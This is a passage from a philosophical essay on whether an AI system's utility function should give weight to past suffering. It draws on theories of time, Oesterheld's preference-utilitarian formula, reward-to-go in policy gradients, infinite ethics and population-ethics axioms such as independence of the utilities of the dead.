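A person-centred score also doesn't fit the form of a utility function, which gives each history one number. The score depends on which history is the actual one, since that determines whose welfare counts. A designer could fix the list of actual people on the day the system starts, but each later birth adds another actual person, and including them can change how the past is scored. If the score is a simple sum of welfare, every good life that begins now adds a reason to be glad of the wars that led to it.

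An impersonalist may accept all this and still think that less suffering is better, no matter who is spared. Kahane's objection is mainly about which attitudes are fitting, so it has less force against an AI system that has no attitudes and only compares totals. The two standpoints lead to the same decision about the relief budget, but they would lead to different decisions for a system that could choose between pasts, such as a superintelligence told to undo past suffering.

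### Whether the past still exists

So far the argument has not depended on any theory of time. According to presentism, only the present exists, so the famine existed but is no longer real. According to eternalism, all times are equally real, so the famine is as real as today's hunger, though it lies in the past. Neither theory seems to settle the value of k.

Parfit (1995) told an interviewer that the bias towards the future can seem justified if the present is an objective feature of the world that moves into the future. He was inclined to think that "now" is no more objective than "here", which supports caring equally about past and future experiences.

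Presentism is a poor basis for future bias, however, because on this theory the future does not exist either. If a relief system can ignore the past famine because it does not exist, it can ignore next year's for the same reason, which few designers would want. Dorato (2023), in *The Affective and Practical Consequences of Presentism and Eternalism*, reads Epicurus as arguing in a similar way that it is irrational to fear death now, since people's deaths do not exist while they are alive.

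Existence could be a reason to give future pains more weight than past ones only if future events exist and past events do not. Hare calls this the shrinking block theory, and he knows of no independent reason to accept it. Even if it were true, past pains *did* exist, and it is not obvious why having existed should count for less. On the better-known growing block theory, the past and present exist and the future does not, so existence would instead be a reason to give more weight to past pains.

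Eternalism fits better with equal weights, but it does not prove them right. An eternalist can agree that the famine is real and still care about it less, just as some people care less about suffering in distant countries. Hare observes that critics can call future bias arbitrary on any of these theories. A presentist wants it to be true that he *was* in pain rather than that he *will be*, and someone can still ask why he should care about that difference.

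Physicists and philosophers have not agreed on a theory of time either, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney told the 80,000 Hours podcast. He shares the common intuition that people move through time towards their future experiences, but he finds it very hard to explain why this should make past experiences matter less without repeating that they are past. The intuition would also be little help to an AI system deciding about the famine, since the victims no longer have future experiences to move towards.

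In *Is Presentism Morally More Desirable than Eternalism?*, Orilia (2025) asks which theory people should hope is true. He has argued for presentism before, but here he writes a dialogue and leaves the verdict to the reader. His presentist describes a victim of torture in a concentration camp. Both speakers agree that the torture happened. Under eternalism, the victim's pain is still part of reality, like the pain of someone suffering far away today, whereas under presentism it no longer is. The presentist concludes that presentism is more desirable because it means there is less pain in reality.

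The eternalist replies that past pleasures would then make eternalism more desirable. The presentist answers with a thought experiment in which a demon tosses a coin. If it lands heads, nothing happens; if it lands tails, two people experience heavenly joy while a third suffers terribly. The speakers agree that everyone would hope for heads, so the absence of pain seems to matter more than the presence of pleasure.

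The eternalist and the presentist also disagree about what makes it true today that the victim suffered. The eternalist suspects that any present fact that could make this true would have to contain the suffering. The presentist replies that it need not, just as a film of the torture does not bring the pain back. This dispute matters little to a designer, because P requires only that the victim suffered, which both sides accept.

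Ernesto Graziani's objection, which Orilia's eternalist takes up, is more serious. Imagine that presentism is true but history was slightly worse, with the abuses in one Nazi camp lasting three months longer. Is that really better than actual history with eternalism true? Let S be all the pain in actual history, and suppose that still being part of reality makes each unit of it worse by a fraction e. Actual history under eternalism then scores −(1 + e)S. The worse history under presentism, with d extra units of pain, scores −(S + d), which is higher whenever d is less than eS. S is so large that even a tiny e would make eS greater than the pain of three more months in the camp. Anyone who finds it unacceptable to rank the worse history higher has to set e at zero or extremely close to it.

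Orilia's presentist concedes that people may be unable to prefer the worse history, but thinks this shows more about how they judge than about the past. He wants to compare the two theories only when the history is the same. Orilia's argument may hold with that limit, but then a designer could not use it, because a utility function has to compare different histories. In any case, the argument could not change how the relief budget is spent, since funding the clinic or the wells cannot make presentism true.

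The presentist finally wonders whether undecided people could choose to believe presentism because it is more desirable. The eternalist doubts that anyone can choose beliefs for that reason. Dorato assumes that only evidence and argument should decide between the theories, which is surely the safer rule for an AI system. A system that adopted whichever theory gave its history the best score could improve the score without helping anyone.

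### Real suffering and possible action

Brian Tomasik, writing on his website Reducing Suffering, favours eternalism. On this view, the suffering of a *Stegosaurus* that an *Allosaurus* ate alive exists eternally, so even a civilisation that ended all future suffering could not eliminate suffering altogether. He concludes that people should reduce suffering as much as they can rather than hold out for perfection.

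He also argues that the designers of an artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle intellectual tasks of every kind, would have two reasons to include past suffering in its utility function. The first is that future intelligences may discover strange ways to reduce past suffering, and people would want them to use these. An agent that gave past suffering no weight would ignore such an opportunity, while including it would change nothing if nobody can affect the past. But the agent could harm living people if it spent resources they need on looking for such an opportunity.

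Tomasik's other reason is a version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes one box, the predictor will have foreseen this and already prevented a million units of past suffering. If the agent takes both, the predictor will prevent a thousand units of future suffering. An agent that ignores the past takes both boxes. If the predictor is reliable and the agent treats its choice as evidence of what the predictor did, it takes one box whenever k, the weight it gives past suffering, is above 0.001. So even a small weight can matter if the choice and the past are connected in this way. Neither of Tomasik's reasons depends on eternalism, because past suffering could be real and still have no connection with anything the agent does.

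In *A Brief Note on Eternalism and Impacting the Future*, Vinding thinks eternalists have overlooked a problem. If the past and the future are equally real, why do they try to affect only the future? He reports Tomasik's reply that if the present were different, the future would be different too. Vinding answers that the past would presumably also have to be different, since a different present would need a different history.

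He lists four ways to respond:

- Show that eternalism is compatible with focusing on the future.
- Try to affect the past about as much as the future.
- Accept that trying to change the future is just as senseless as trying to change the past.
- Become less confident in eternalism.

Vinding leans towards the last. He argues that relativity neither requires nor rules out an objective present, and that many people are overconfident about eternalism.

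The first response seems better than he allows. If the laws of nature are fixed, a decision to fund the wells instead of the clinic might require some difference in the past, but nobody has reason to expect that difference to include a milder famine. We do have good reason to expect a clinic to reduce deaths next year. An agent needs this kind of predictable connection between its choices and their results, and an eternalist can say that it normally runs only from the present to the future. This is a reason to aim actions at the future, but it does not make past suffering less bad.

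Tarsney suggests that altruists who want people's goals to be realised may have to care about the goals of people who have died. If a woman who died in a famine wanted her village to survive, digging wells there could still serve that wish, though it cannot relieve the hunger she suffered.

An impartial AI system therefore has no good reason to give her past hunger less weight than the same hunger next year, whichever theory of time is true. Because the past is the same whichever option it chooses, the system could give both full weight and still spend its whole budget on next year's hunger. Whether a term for past suffering can ever change what the system does depends on how its objective combines past and future welfare, and on whether its choices are connected with the past at all.

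## An agent that adds up all welfare that ever occurs

Oesterheld's formalisation of preference utilitarianism, the view that one should satisfy the preferences of all beings as far as possible, gives the dead the same standing as the living. He suggests that such a formula could in theory serve as an AI system's specification. A system that summed experienced welfare over all of history would count the famine in full, but under a few assumptions it would divide the relief budget exactly as a system that ignored the famine would.

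### Oesterheld's formula

Oesterheld's model world is a cellular automaton, and a history h is its complete sequence of states. He does not start from a list of agents. Any pattern on a finite set of cells counts as a structure, whether it resembles a person or a stone, and he infers from the structure itself what it wants, if anything. With Pr for probability, the score of a history is

U(h) = Σᵢ Σₛ Σᵤ Pr(u | s at i) × u(h)

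The formula is easiest to read from right to left:

- u(h) is the number that a possible goal u assigns to the entire history.
- Pr(u | s at i) is the probability that u is the goal of structure s, given that s exists at time step i.
- The sum over u weights every possible goal by its probability, which gives the structure's welfare.
- The sum over s adds up the welfare of all structures at step i.
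- The sum over i repeats this for every time step, from step 0 onward without end.

The probabilities come from Bayes' theorem:

Pr(u | s at i) = Pr(s at i | u) × Pr(u) / Pr(s at i)

The first factor on the right is the chance that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximise u would pick this structure. This chance is small if many other structures would promote u just as well, which makes u a less likely goal for this one. For example, entropy increases with or without most structures, so increasing entropy is probably not the goal of a structure that does so. The second factor is how plausible the goal is to begin with, and Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals a higher probability. The denominator is the chance of picking the structure whatever the goal. Oesterheld hopes that stones and other meaningless patterns will mostly receive constant goals, which give every history the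 same number and so don't influence decisions.

The past enters the utility function in two places. The sum over time steps starts at the beginning of the world rather than at the moment of choice, so a woman who starved a century ago adds a term for every step at which she was alive. Each goal also applies to the whole history, so some of her terms can still change. Suppose hunger contributes −10 to her welfare over her whole life, and her village's survival would contribute +2. The −10 is settled and belongs to the past term P, while the +2 is still open and so belongs with F, even though she is dead.

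This can affect the relief budget. Suppose the clinic would give living people 120 units of welfare and the wells would give them 100. If 30 dead villagers each wanted the village to have wells, and fulfilling each of those wishes adds one unit, the wells provide 130 units in total and the clinic 120. An agent using Oesterheld's formula may therefore act on behalf of the dead, but only to fulfil wishes that can still be fulfilled. In the proof below, welfare means experienced welfare, so that everything the dead contribute is in P.

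Oesterheld acknowledges that the formula is incomputable, that applying it to the real world would require complete information down to the level of particles, and that trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the total. These problems do not affect the proof, which applies to any objective that adds past welfare to future welfare.

### Why the past term cancels

Let a and b be two acts, and suppose that neither has any bearing on past welfare. Then

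U(a) = P + F(a)

U(b) = P + F(b)

U(a) − U(b) = F(a) − F(b)

The agent prefers act a to act b exactly when F(a) is greater than F(b), so U ranks acts as F alone does, and the ranking is separable from the past. The same holds for any weight k on the past term, because kP is the same for both acts. A time-neutral agent and a forward-looking agent that agree about the future therefore make the same choices, even though they rank histories differently.

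The agent will not know P exactly, but it doesn't need to. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so

E[U | a] = E[P | a] + E[F | a]

If the act has no bearing on the past, E[P | a] is the same for every act and cancels as before. P and F need not be independent of each other. Suppose the famine was either severe or mild, with equal probability, and a severe famine would be a sign that the district's groundwater is unreliable and that it needs deep wells:

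| | If the famine was severe | If it was mild | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past term P | −1,000,000,000,000 | −2,000,000,000 | −501,000,000,000 |
| F if the system funds the clinic | 90 | 150 | 120 |
| F if the system funds the wells | 150 | 50 | 100 |

The expected total is −500,999,999,880 for the clinic and −500,999,999,900 for the wells. The clinic is ahead by 20 units, as it would be if P were zero. If the system then finds records showing that the famine was severe, it should switch to the wells, which are now ahead 150 to 90. A forward-looking system would switch too, because the records change its forecast of the future.

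Computing the total can make the system's decisions worse. If P is −10¹⁸, a computer using standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic can store only numbers about 128 apart at that size. It rounds −10¹⁸ + 120 and −10¹⁸ + 100 to the same value, so the clinic and the wells tie. A designer who wants the past to count in full should still have the system compare F(a) with F(b) directly.

### Rewards that came before the action

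Engineers rely on the same cancellation when they train agents by reinforcement learning. A policy gives each action a probability in each state, and these probabilities depend on adjustable parameters θ. A policy-gradient method runs the policy for many episodes and adjusts θ to make well-rewarded actions more likely. In the simplest version, the adjustment for the action at step t is, on average,

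E[∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) × R]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, ∇ log π is the change in θ that would make the action more likely, and R is the total reward for the episode. R includes rewards that arrived before the action. Call that part B. Given everything that happened up to state sₜ, B is a fixed number, so its average contribution is

B × Σₐ π(a | sₜ) ∇ log π(a | sₜ) = B × Σₐ ∇π(a | sₜ) = B × ∇1 = 0

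The first step holds because π × ∇ log π equals ∇π, and the second because the action probabilities always add up to 1. On average, only the rewards from step t onward, called the reward-to-go, affect the gradient. Siboni (2026) gives this proof in *On the "Causality" Step in Policy Gradient Derivations* because textbooks often say only that an action cannot influence earlier rewards. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) splits the return into a past part and a reward-to-go, much like P and F, and proves that the past part vanishes.

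OpenAI's *Spinning Up Documentation*, a course for newcomers to the field, presents the result under the heading "Don't Let the Past Distract You". Past rewards contribute zero on average but not in each episode, so they add noise, and training needs more episodes to average it out.

Rewards from before a choice can add a lot of noise to training. Suppose a policy with one parameter chooses between the clinic and the wells with equal probability, and ∇ log π is +0.5 for the clinic and −0.5 for the wells. The clinic earns a reward of 12 and the wells earn 10. With the reward-to-go, the adjustment is +6 after the clinic and −5 after the wells, for an average of +0.5. If we add a reward of −1,000 from before the choice, the adjustments become −494 and +495. The average is still +0.5, but a single episode now gives almost no information about which option is better, and training would need about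 8,000 times as many episodes for the same precision.

The proof does not work for rewards that come after the action, because they can carry information about which action the agent took and so cannot be treated as a constant. OpenAI's *Extra Material*, a supplement to the course, gives the example of someone who is equally likely each morning to go jogging or go to work early. Knowing what happened the day before doesn't change the odds, but if we know she later arrived at work early, we can conclude that she did not jog.

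A method that uses the reward-to-go still maximises the expected total reward for the whole episode, and each reward still counts towards every action that came before it. Using the reward-to-go therefore does not make the objective forward-looking, and a designer cannot tell from this part of the training code whether the objective values the past.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the result as an instance of a general rule: removing a term that does not depend on the chosen action does not change the average adjustment. Past suffering is such a term in the relief case, however large it is.

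### What the proof assumes

P cancels only if the function is additive, P is finite, and the act neither changes the past nor provides evidence about it.

Siboni's reinforcement learning proof is similarly limited because it assumes that the environment does not depend on the policy's parameters. A predictor that read the policy and gave rewards in advance would violate that assumption.

The condition that P is finite can fail even if the universe began a finite time ago. A finite stretch of time guarantees a finite total only if finitely many beings live in it. If space is infinite and contains life throughout, infinitely many beings have already suffered. The same can happen within a single time step in Oesterheld's model, because the model allows infinitely many cells.

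### When the total is infinite

Suppose the past contains infinite suffering and only finite joy, so that P = −∞. Then the clinic scores −∞ + 120 and the wells score −∞ + 100, which are both −∞. The system cannot subtract P from both sides, because −∞ minus −∞ has no defined value. If the past contains infinite joy as well as infinite suffering, P is also undefined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this threat "infinitarian paralysis" in *Infinite Ethics*. An agent can affect only a finite amount of good or bad, and Bostrom points out that adding or subtracting a finite amount does not change an infinite quantity.

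A small chance of an infinite past is enough to cause the problem. If the system gives it a probability of one in a million, the expected value of P is still −∞, and every option has the same expected score.

Setting k to zero would help only if the infinity were confined to the past. In an infinite universe with life throughout, infinitely many beings elsewhere will also suffer tomorrow, so F is infinite or undefined too.

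The usual repair is to compare the options being by being before adding anything up. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, call this principle Sum of Differences. It works with "locations", which may be people or positions in space and time, and a location that does not exist in an outcome counts as zero. Their example, adapted to the relief case, looks like this:

| | Each past victim | Villager 1 | Villager 2 | Villager 3 |
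|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | −10 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wells | −10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

There may be infinitely many past victims, but the difference for each is zero. The differences add up to 1, so the clinic is better. Oesterheld proposes a similar comparison in a footnote, where he warns against confusing an infinite series with its value. Two series can both diverge while the series of their differences converges.

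Tarsney and Wilkinson extend the principle to uncertain outcomes. For each location and each possible level of welfare, the agent takes the probability of that level under one option, subtracts its probability under the other, and multiplies the result by the level. It then adds up the products. If a past victim may have suffered 10 units or 1,000, but the probabilities are the same under both options, she contributes zero to the sum, so the agent can ignore her without knowing how much she suffered.

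This repair may not fully fix Oesterheld's own formula. Its terms for the dead can vary with the agent's act, because their goals apply to the whole history. If every simple enough goal has some probability, infinitely many dead structures could count as caring very slightly about whether the district gets a clinic or wells. The resulting differences might cancel, but their sum might also grow without limit or depend on the order of addition. Counting only experienced welfare avoids this problem.

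Another repair, from Ord's *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), assigns infinite sums values from the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers to include infinitely many different infinite ones. There, 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals an infinite number ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω. If P is −10ω, then −10ω + 120 is greater than −10ω + 100, and the original proof works again. Some sums have no single definite value, such as 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + …, which is positive or negative depending on a technical choice in constructing the hyperreals. But adding 7 to one of its terms raises the sum by exactly 7 either way, so even a past whose total is indeterminate would usually cancel.

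Both repairs have limits when an act affects infinitely many beings. Suppose an act raises the probability that an infinite population will exist from 0.50 to 0.51. If every life in it would have a value of +1, the differences add up to +∞ and the act is better. If the lives would alternate between +1 and −1, the sum of the differences depends on the order in which they are added, so Sum of Differences cannot rank the options. Tarsney and Wilkinson think present choices might have such effects, for instance if people's descendants learn to create new universes. An agent that treats its choice as evidence about what its duplicates do in distant regions could face the same difficulty. These cases are at least as much a problem for comparing futures as for cancelling the past.

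Designers also have to decide whether the locations of welfare are people or regions of space and time. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, notes that a theory cannot accept both that raising welfare in every region makes a world better and that raising it for every person does. The choice does not affect how the past counts in the relief budget decision, because the past is the same for every person and place under both budget options. It would matter to a system comparing the actual past with one in which different people lived.

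### If every possible history happens

Knutzen, in *Every History*, raises a problem that would remain even with a successful method of adding or comparing. Many cosmological models that physicists take seriously allow an infinite universe. Knutzen argues that in such a universe it is plausible that every physically possible finite history occurs somewhere, and that nothing anyone does affects which histories occur. Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin (2006), in *Philosophical implications of inflationary cosmology*, had already argued that every history with a non-zero probability occurs in infinitely many regions.

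In Knutzen's example, you can help someone called Ayumi with little sacrifice. But the universe contains infinitely many near-copies of the two of you, and some of your copies will refuse to help. If the copies help in two thirds of cases, the laws of physics explain that proportion, and your decision does not change it. Your help therefore makes Ayumi better off but does not change the moral quality of the world as a whole.

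The same reasoning would apply to the famine. There would be regions where the rains came and the district's near-copy never starved, and others where the famine was worse. A whole-history function might still rank a world without famines above the actual one, but it could no longer treat the district's bad luck as making the whole world worse than it might have been, because the world would include both the famine and its absence whatever happened in this district.

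Knutzen accepts that you should help Ayumi, and he does not conclude that nothing matters. He assumes for the sake of argument that some rule for infinite worlds implies that you should help her, but asks why an agent that values all places equally should care what happens in its own region. He argues that ethics in an infinite universe needs a "view from here", which could be part of a consequentialist or a nonconsequentialist theory. *Infinite ethics and the limits of impartiality* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that a rational agent that wants only what is best for each of infinitely many individuals must care about some of them more than others.

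A defender of the impartial agent can reasonably reply that a copy of Ayumi who gets help elsewhere would have got it anyway, so her good fortune does not make up for this Ayumi's need. Sum of Differences captures this because it compares how each individual fares under each option. Knutzen's challenge is stronger against an agent that cares only about the overall pattern of value. The challenge also concerns what would justify the agent's choice, so a relief system that compares individuals can choose the clinic even if no one answers it.

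His remedy still affects which utility function a designer would write. He suggests limiting the aim of promoting value to "around here", which could mean everything that people can still affect. That limit excludes the famine and makes the function forward-looking. A designer could instead include the whole past of a local region, such as the space we can observe. The famine would then count in full, P would be finite if the region had held only finitely many beings, and the system would still fund the clinic.

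## An agent that maximises an average or a bounded total

The famine cancelled out of the relief decision because the objective was a sum. Many philosophers and economists doubt that the value of a world is a sum. Some judge a world by the average welfare of the people in it, and others hold that extra welfare counts for less the more there already is. An agent with either kind of objective may choose differently because of how the dead lived, even if it knows that its choice can't alter the past and isn't evidence about it.

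Suppose 100 people have lived and died, each with a lifetime welfare of 1, and 10 people are alive whose lifetime welfare will be 5. An AI system can help 10 more people come into existence, each with a lifetime welfare of 3, without making anyone else worse off.

| | Without the new people | With the new people |
|---|---|---|
| Average over everyone who ever lives | 150/110 = 1.36 | 180/120 = 1.5 |
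| Average over the living | 50/10 = 5 | 80/20 = 4 |

An agent that maximises average welfare over the whole of history adds the 10 people, but an agent that maximises the average among the living does not. An agent that maximises total welfare adds them however well or badly the dead lived, because they add 30 units to the total.

A new person raises an average only if their welfare is above it, and here the average depends largely on the dead. If the dead had lived at welfare 2.8 instead of 1, the whole-history average would already be 3, and the agent would be indifferent to adding a person at welfare 3. If they had lived any better, the agent would refuse. The number of dead people matters too, because with only 10 dead, each at welfare 1, the average would again be 3.

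Averaging over the living avoids this dependence on the dead, but it has a worse problem. *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) points out that average utilitarianism, applied to a single period, recommends painlessly killing anyone whose welfare is below average, as long as this affects nobody else. An average over all lives still counts a person after she dies, so killing her only cuts short a life that would have gone better.

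### A total with a ceiling and a floor

A designer may prefer a total to an average but worry that the agent will stake everything on a tiny chance of an astronomical payoff. A common remedy is to bound the utility function, so that no amount of welfare can take it past a certain value. Let W be the total welfare of history, P + F, and let the agent maximise the expected value of

u(W) = W/(1 + |W|)

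This function always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the agent can either produce 1 unit of welfare for certain or take an even chance of producing 2 units or nothing.

| | Sure gain of 1 | Even chance of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P = 0 | u(1) = 0.500 | ½u(2) + ½u(0) = 0.333 |
| P = −10 | u(−9) = −0.900 | ½u(−8) + ½u(−10) = −0.899 |

The agent takes the sure gain if its past is neutral and gambles if its past is bad, because the function is steepest at zero and flattens out in both directions. Above zero, each unit adds less than the one before, which makes the agent cautious. Below zero, each unit adds more, which makes it favour risk. For these two options, the agent switches at P = −1.

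This can make living people worse off. When P is −10, the agent still gambles if the prize shrinks from 2 units to 1.84, although the gamble is then worth only 0.92 units on average. It gives up a guaranteed benefit to people alive now because others suffered before those people were born.

Linear functions don't have this problem, because a known P cancels. Exponential functions avoid it in a different way. If u(W) = −e^(−cW), with c above zero, then for a gain of x

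u(P + x) = −e^(−c(P + x)) = e^(−cP) × (−e^(−cx))

A known past multiplies every option's expected utility by the same positive number, e^(−cP), so it doesn't change how the agent ranks the options. With c = 1, the agent takes the sure gain in the example whatever the value of P.

Apart from shifting and rescaling, the linear and exponential functions are the only smooth increasing functions with this property. An agent's attitude to small gambles depends on the ratio of the function's curvature to its slope. If no known past can change that attitude, the ratio must be the same everywhere. A ratio of zero gives a linear function, and any other constant gives an exponential. All of these functions are unbounded in at least one direction, so any function bounded both above and below makes some choices depend on the past.

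An exponential function also needs the past to be known, or at least unrelated to how the options will turn out. With c = 1, an agent that is unsure whether P is 0 or −10 gives outcomes in the bad scenario about 22,000 (e^10) times as much weight as those in the other. In the relief case, where a severe famine would suggest unreliable groundwater, such an agent would plan almost entirely for a severe famine even if the famine was probably mild. A linear function would weight the two scenarios by their probabilities.

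### The Egyptology objection

Philosophers have discussed this dependence on the past mostly as an objection to average utilitarianism. McMahan (1981) raised the objection in a review essay on obligations to future generations, and Parfit gave it the usual form in *Reasons and Persons*. Suppose a couple are deciding whether to have a child. If the best world is the one with the highest average welfare over all of history, having the child makes the world better only if the child's life will go better than the average life so far. That average includes the ancient Egyptians, so the couple would have a reason to find out how happy the Egyptians were. Parfit thought it obvious that research in Egyptology could not be relevant to their decision.

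Blackorby and colleagues use a smaller example. A parent has a handicapped child whose lifetime welfare will be 0 without extra resources. The parent can spend the resources on this child (option x) or have a second child and spend them on that one (option y). The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead.

| | Parent | First child | Second child | Average if Euclid's welfare was 4 | Average if it was −10 |
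|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option x | 6 | 5 | none | 5 | 0.33 |
| Option y | 6 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 |

The average is higher when the parent helps the first child, unless Euclid's life was terrible, with a welfare below −8, in which case it is higher when the parent has a second child. This is hard to accept because nothing in Euclid's life affects either child. Total welfare gives the same ranking whatever Euclid's life was like, but it favours having the second child, 12 to 11, and Blackorby and colleagues note that many people find this wrong too.

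### Independence of the utilities of the dead

*Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert, 1995) turned the intuition behind the objection into an axiom called "independence of the utilities of the dead". Suppose two possible histories share some people whose lives are already over and went equally well in both. The axiom requires that the ranking of the two histories not depend on how well those lives went.

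The axiom does little alone. Its companions, in the form that Blackorby and colleagues gave them in 2001, are:

- Strong Pareto: if the same people live in both histories and nobody is worse off in one of them, it is at least as good, and it is better if somebody is better off.
- Continuity: small changes in welfare do not cause sudden jumps from better to worse.
- Anonymity: swapping the identities of the people who live makes no difference.
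- Existence of critical levels: for every history there is some level of welfare at which adding one more person leaves it exactly as good as before.

The 1995 paper shows that the axiom leads to what its authors call critical-level generalised utilitarianism, which gives a history the value

Σ [g(wᵢ) − g(c)]

The sum runs over everyone who ever lives. wᵢ is person i's lifetime welfare, c is a critical level that is the same for all histories, and g is an increasing function, which can give more weight to people who are badly off. With g(w) = w and c = 0, the formula is total welfare. For any g and c, the terms for the dead cancel, as they do in total welfare.

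An axiom about the dead forces the objective to be a sum over everybody because these principles depend only on how much welfare each life contains, not on when the person lived. Any group of people unaffected by a choice could, in another history with the same welfare levels, have lived and died long ago. Since their welfare cannot matter to the choice in that history, it cannot matter in the actual one. Independence of the dead therefore implies independence of everyone unaffected, which together with continuity leads to an additive formula. For much the same reason, the paper also rules out giving people less weight because they are born later.

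The axiom does not let an agent ignore all of the past. The working-paper version, *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (1995), argues that an ethically acceptable principle must give history some weight. Suppose the critical level is 2 and a seventy-year-old woman has had 6 units of welfare, with 1 more to come. Counting her whole life, the world is better if she lives, since 7 − 2 is more than 6 − 2. An agent that counted only the future would score her remaining life at 1 − 2 = −1 and her painless death at 0, since death would leave no future life to count, so it would prefer her to die. An agent can therefore safely ignore lives that are over, but not the earlier part of lives still going on. That part also matters if g gives priority to people with bad pasts.

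Blackorby and colleagues later defended a stronger condition, existence independence, under which the ranking cannot depend even on whether unaffected people exist. They imagine humans who leave Earth, settle a distant planet and lose contact. It seems odd that the right decision for the colonists should depend on how many people live on Earth or how they are doing. Existence independence also has a practical advantage, because information about the long dead is very hard to obtain.

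### Accepting dependence on the past

The Egyptology objection is strong, but some people reasonably think that the ways of avoiding it are worse. Blackorby and colleagues prove that no principle can satisfy their four basic axioms, make rankings independent of unaffected people's welfare, never favour adding lives that are not worth living, and avoid both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions. The repugnant conclusion is that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes. The sadistic conclusion is that a population in which every life is bad can be better than a larger one in which every life is good. Total welfare leads to the repugnant conclusion, and a sum with a positive critical level leads to the sadistic one. A whole-history average leads to neither, so its defenders can accept dependence on the past in order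 to avoid both.

Another reply allows the number of the dead to matter but not their welfare. Someone might think that an extra person adds less value if very many people have already lived. Blackorby and colleagues accept that a case could be made for this, although they prefer full independence. An AI system with such an objective would need a rough headcount of the past, which is easier to get than a record of everyone's welfare.

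The system could also average welfare within each generation and add up the averages, so that the lives of ancient Egyptians no longer affect whether it should add new people. If the dead in the opening example are one generation, and the living and the new people are another, adding the new people lowers the score from 1 + 5 to 1 + 4, however well or badly the dead lived. But the same objection then applies to distant contemporaries, since whether a couple in Norway should have a child would depend on how people are doing in Peru.

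Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, consider a more radical version, in which the agent applies its average only to beings in its causal future. One of their objections is that making the world better is a compelling reason to act, but it is much harder to explain why an agent should improve its own future region while making the world as a whole worse. Another is that agents with this restriction can work against each other even if they share the same theory and information, because agents at different times count different populations.

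A defender could instead accept the ranking but deny that it determines what the couple should do. Perhaps a world with a higher average is better, but people are allowed to have children without considering the average. This is plausible for a couple, but it would not apply to an AI system that chooses whatever its utility function ranks highest, since the system has no separate rule about what it may do.

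### Half a sextillion animals

The examples so far have used tiny pasts. Tarsney and Thomas ask what happens when the past is as large as the real one. They call everyone whose number and welfare stay the same whichever option the agent takes the *background population*. Suppose it contains Z individuals with average welfare c. Adding n people with a total welfare of T changes the average by

(T − cn)/(Z + n)

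If Z is much larger than n, the denominator is almost the same for every option, so the agent in effect ranks the options by T − cn, which is a sum with a critical level of c. With a large enough past, an agent that maximises an average therefore behaves like one that adds up welfare above the background average.

In the earlier example of 10 living people at welfare 5, suppose the system can either raise each of them to 6 or add 10 new people at 3. With no dead people, the averages are 6 and 4, so the system helps the living. With 100 dead people at welfare 1, the averages are 1.45 and 1.5, so it adds the new people. The two options tie at 40 dead people. Above that number, the system makes the same choice as one that maximises a sum with a critical level of 1, where helping the living adds 10 and creating the new people adds 20.

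Tarsney and Thomas estimate the size of the actual background population from the number of animals alive today. There are at least 10¹¹ wild mammals. They assume that past numbers were similar or larger and that one animal in ten died each year, a death rate that is probably much too low. Over the 66 million years since the extinction of the dinosaurs, this gives 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals. A similar calculation for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10²⁰. Humans add very little to either total, since only about 10¹¹ have ever been born and fewer than 10¹⁰ are alive now.

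Tarsney and Thomas argue that the background stays large even if a mouse counts for less than a person. If each mammal counts in proportion to its lifespan and its number of cortical neurons, the total is still about 10¹³, a thousand times the present human population. Leaving out the past would not make the background small either, because most choices hardly affect the roughly 10¹² mammals that will live over the next century.

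This greatly affects how an averaging agent treats the risk of an existential catastrophe, by which Tarsney and Thomas mean an event that drastically reduces the future population. They assume 10¹⁰ people now at welfare 1, a possible 10¹⁷ future people at welfare 2, a background population at welfare 0, and a 50% chance of catastrophe. The table converts their results into the share of its own welfare that the present generation should give up to lower that chance by one in a billion.

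| Objective | Background population | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Average | None | 0.0000002% |
| Average | 10¹³ | 0.0004% |
| Average | 10²⁰ | 2% |
| Sum with critical level 0 | Any | 2% |

Counting past animals therefore makes the averaging agent willing to sacrifice ten million times as much. If a designer chose an average to keep the agent from sacrificing the present for an enormous future, including every fish that ever lived in that average would produce nearly the opposite result.

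Tarsney and Thomas prove similar results for other non-additive objectives. Several that penalise inequality come to resemble a sum that gives priority to the badly off. An exception is an objective that ranks everyone from worst off to best off and gives each person a fixed fraction of the weight of the next worse-off person. With a large background, it becomes so extreme that tiny benefits to the worse off often outweigh astronomical benefits to people only slightly better off. It is meant for populations of varying size, so this looks like a serious defect.

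The agent's choices still depend on the past, because c is the average welfare of the background. If most past animals died young and in pain, c may be slightly below zero, and the agent will then favour creating people whose lives are slightly bad, as long as they are less bad than c. If c is above zero, the agent may prefer adding a few miserable lives to adding a great many mildly good ones. These results closely resemble the repugnant and sadistic conclusions, which the average was supposed to avoid, and this weakens the case for accepting its dependence on the dead. The Egyptians no longer matter much, since 10¹¹ humans barely affect an average over 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates, but the couple would need to know about the welfare of prehistoric fish.

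### A target for the whole of history

Some designers might prefer an agent that aims for a good enough result instead of the best one. Suppose they tell an AI system to bring history's total, W, above zero, so that the good outweighs the bad. The system's utility is 1 if W ends up above zero and 0 otherwise. This goal sounds modest, and the designers may expect the system to stop once it has succeeded.

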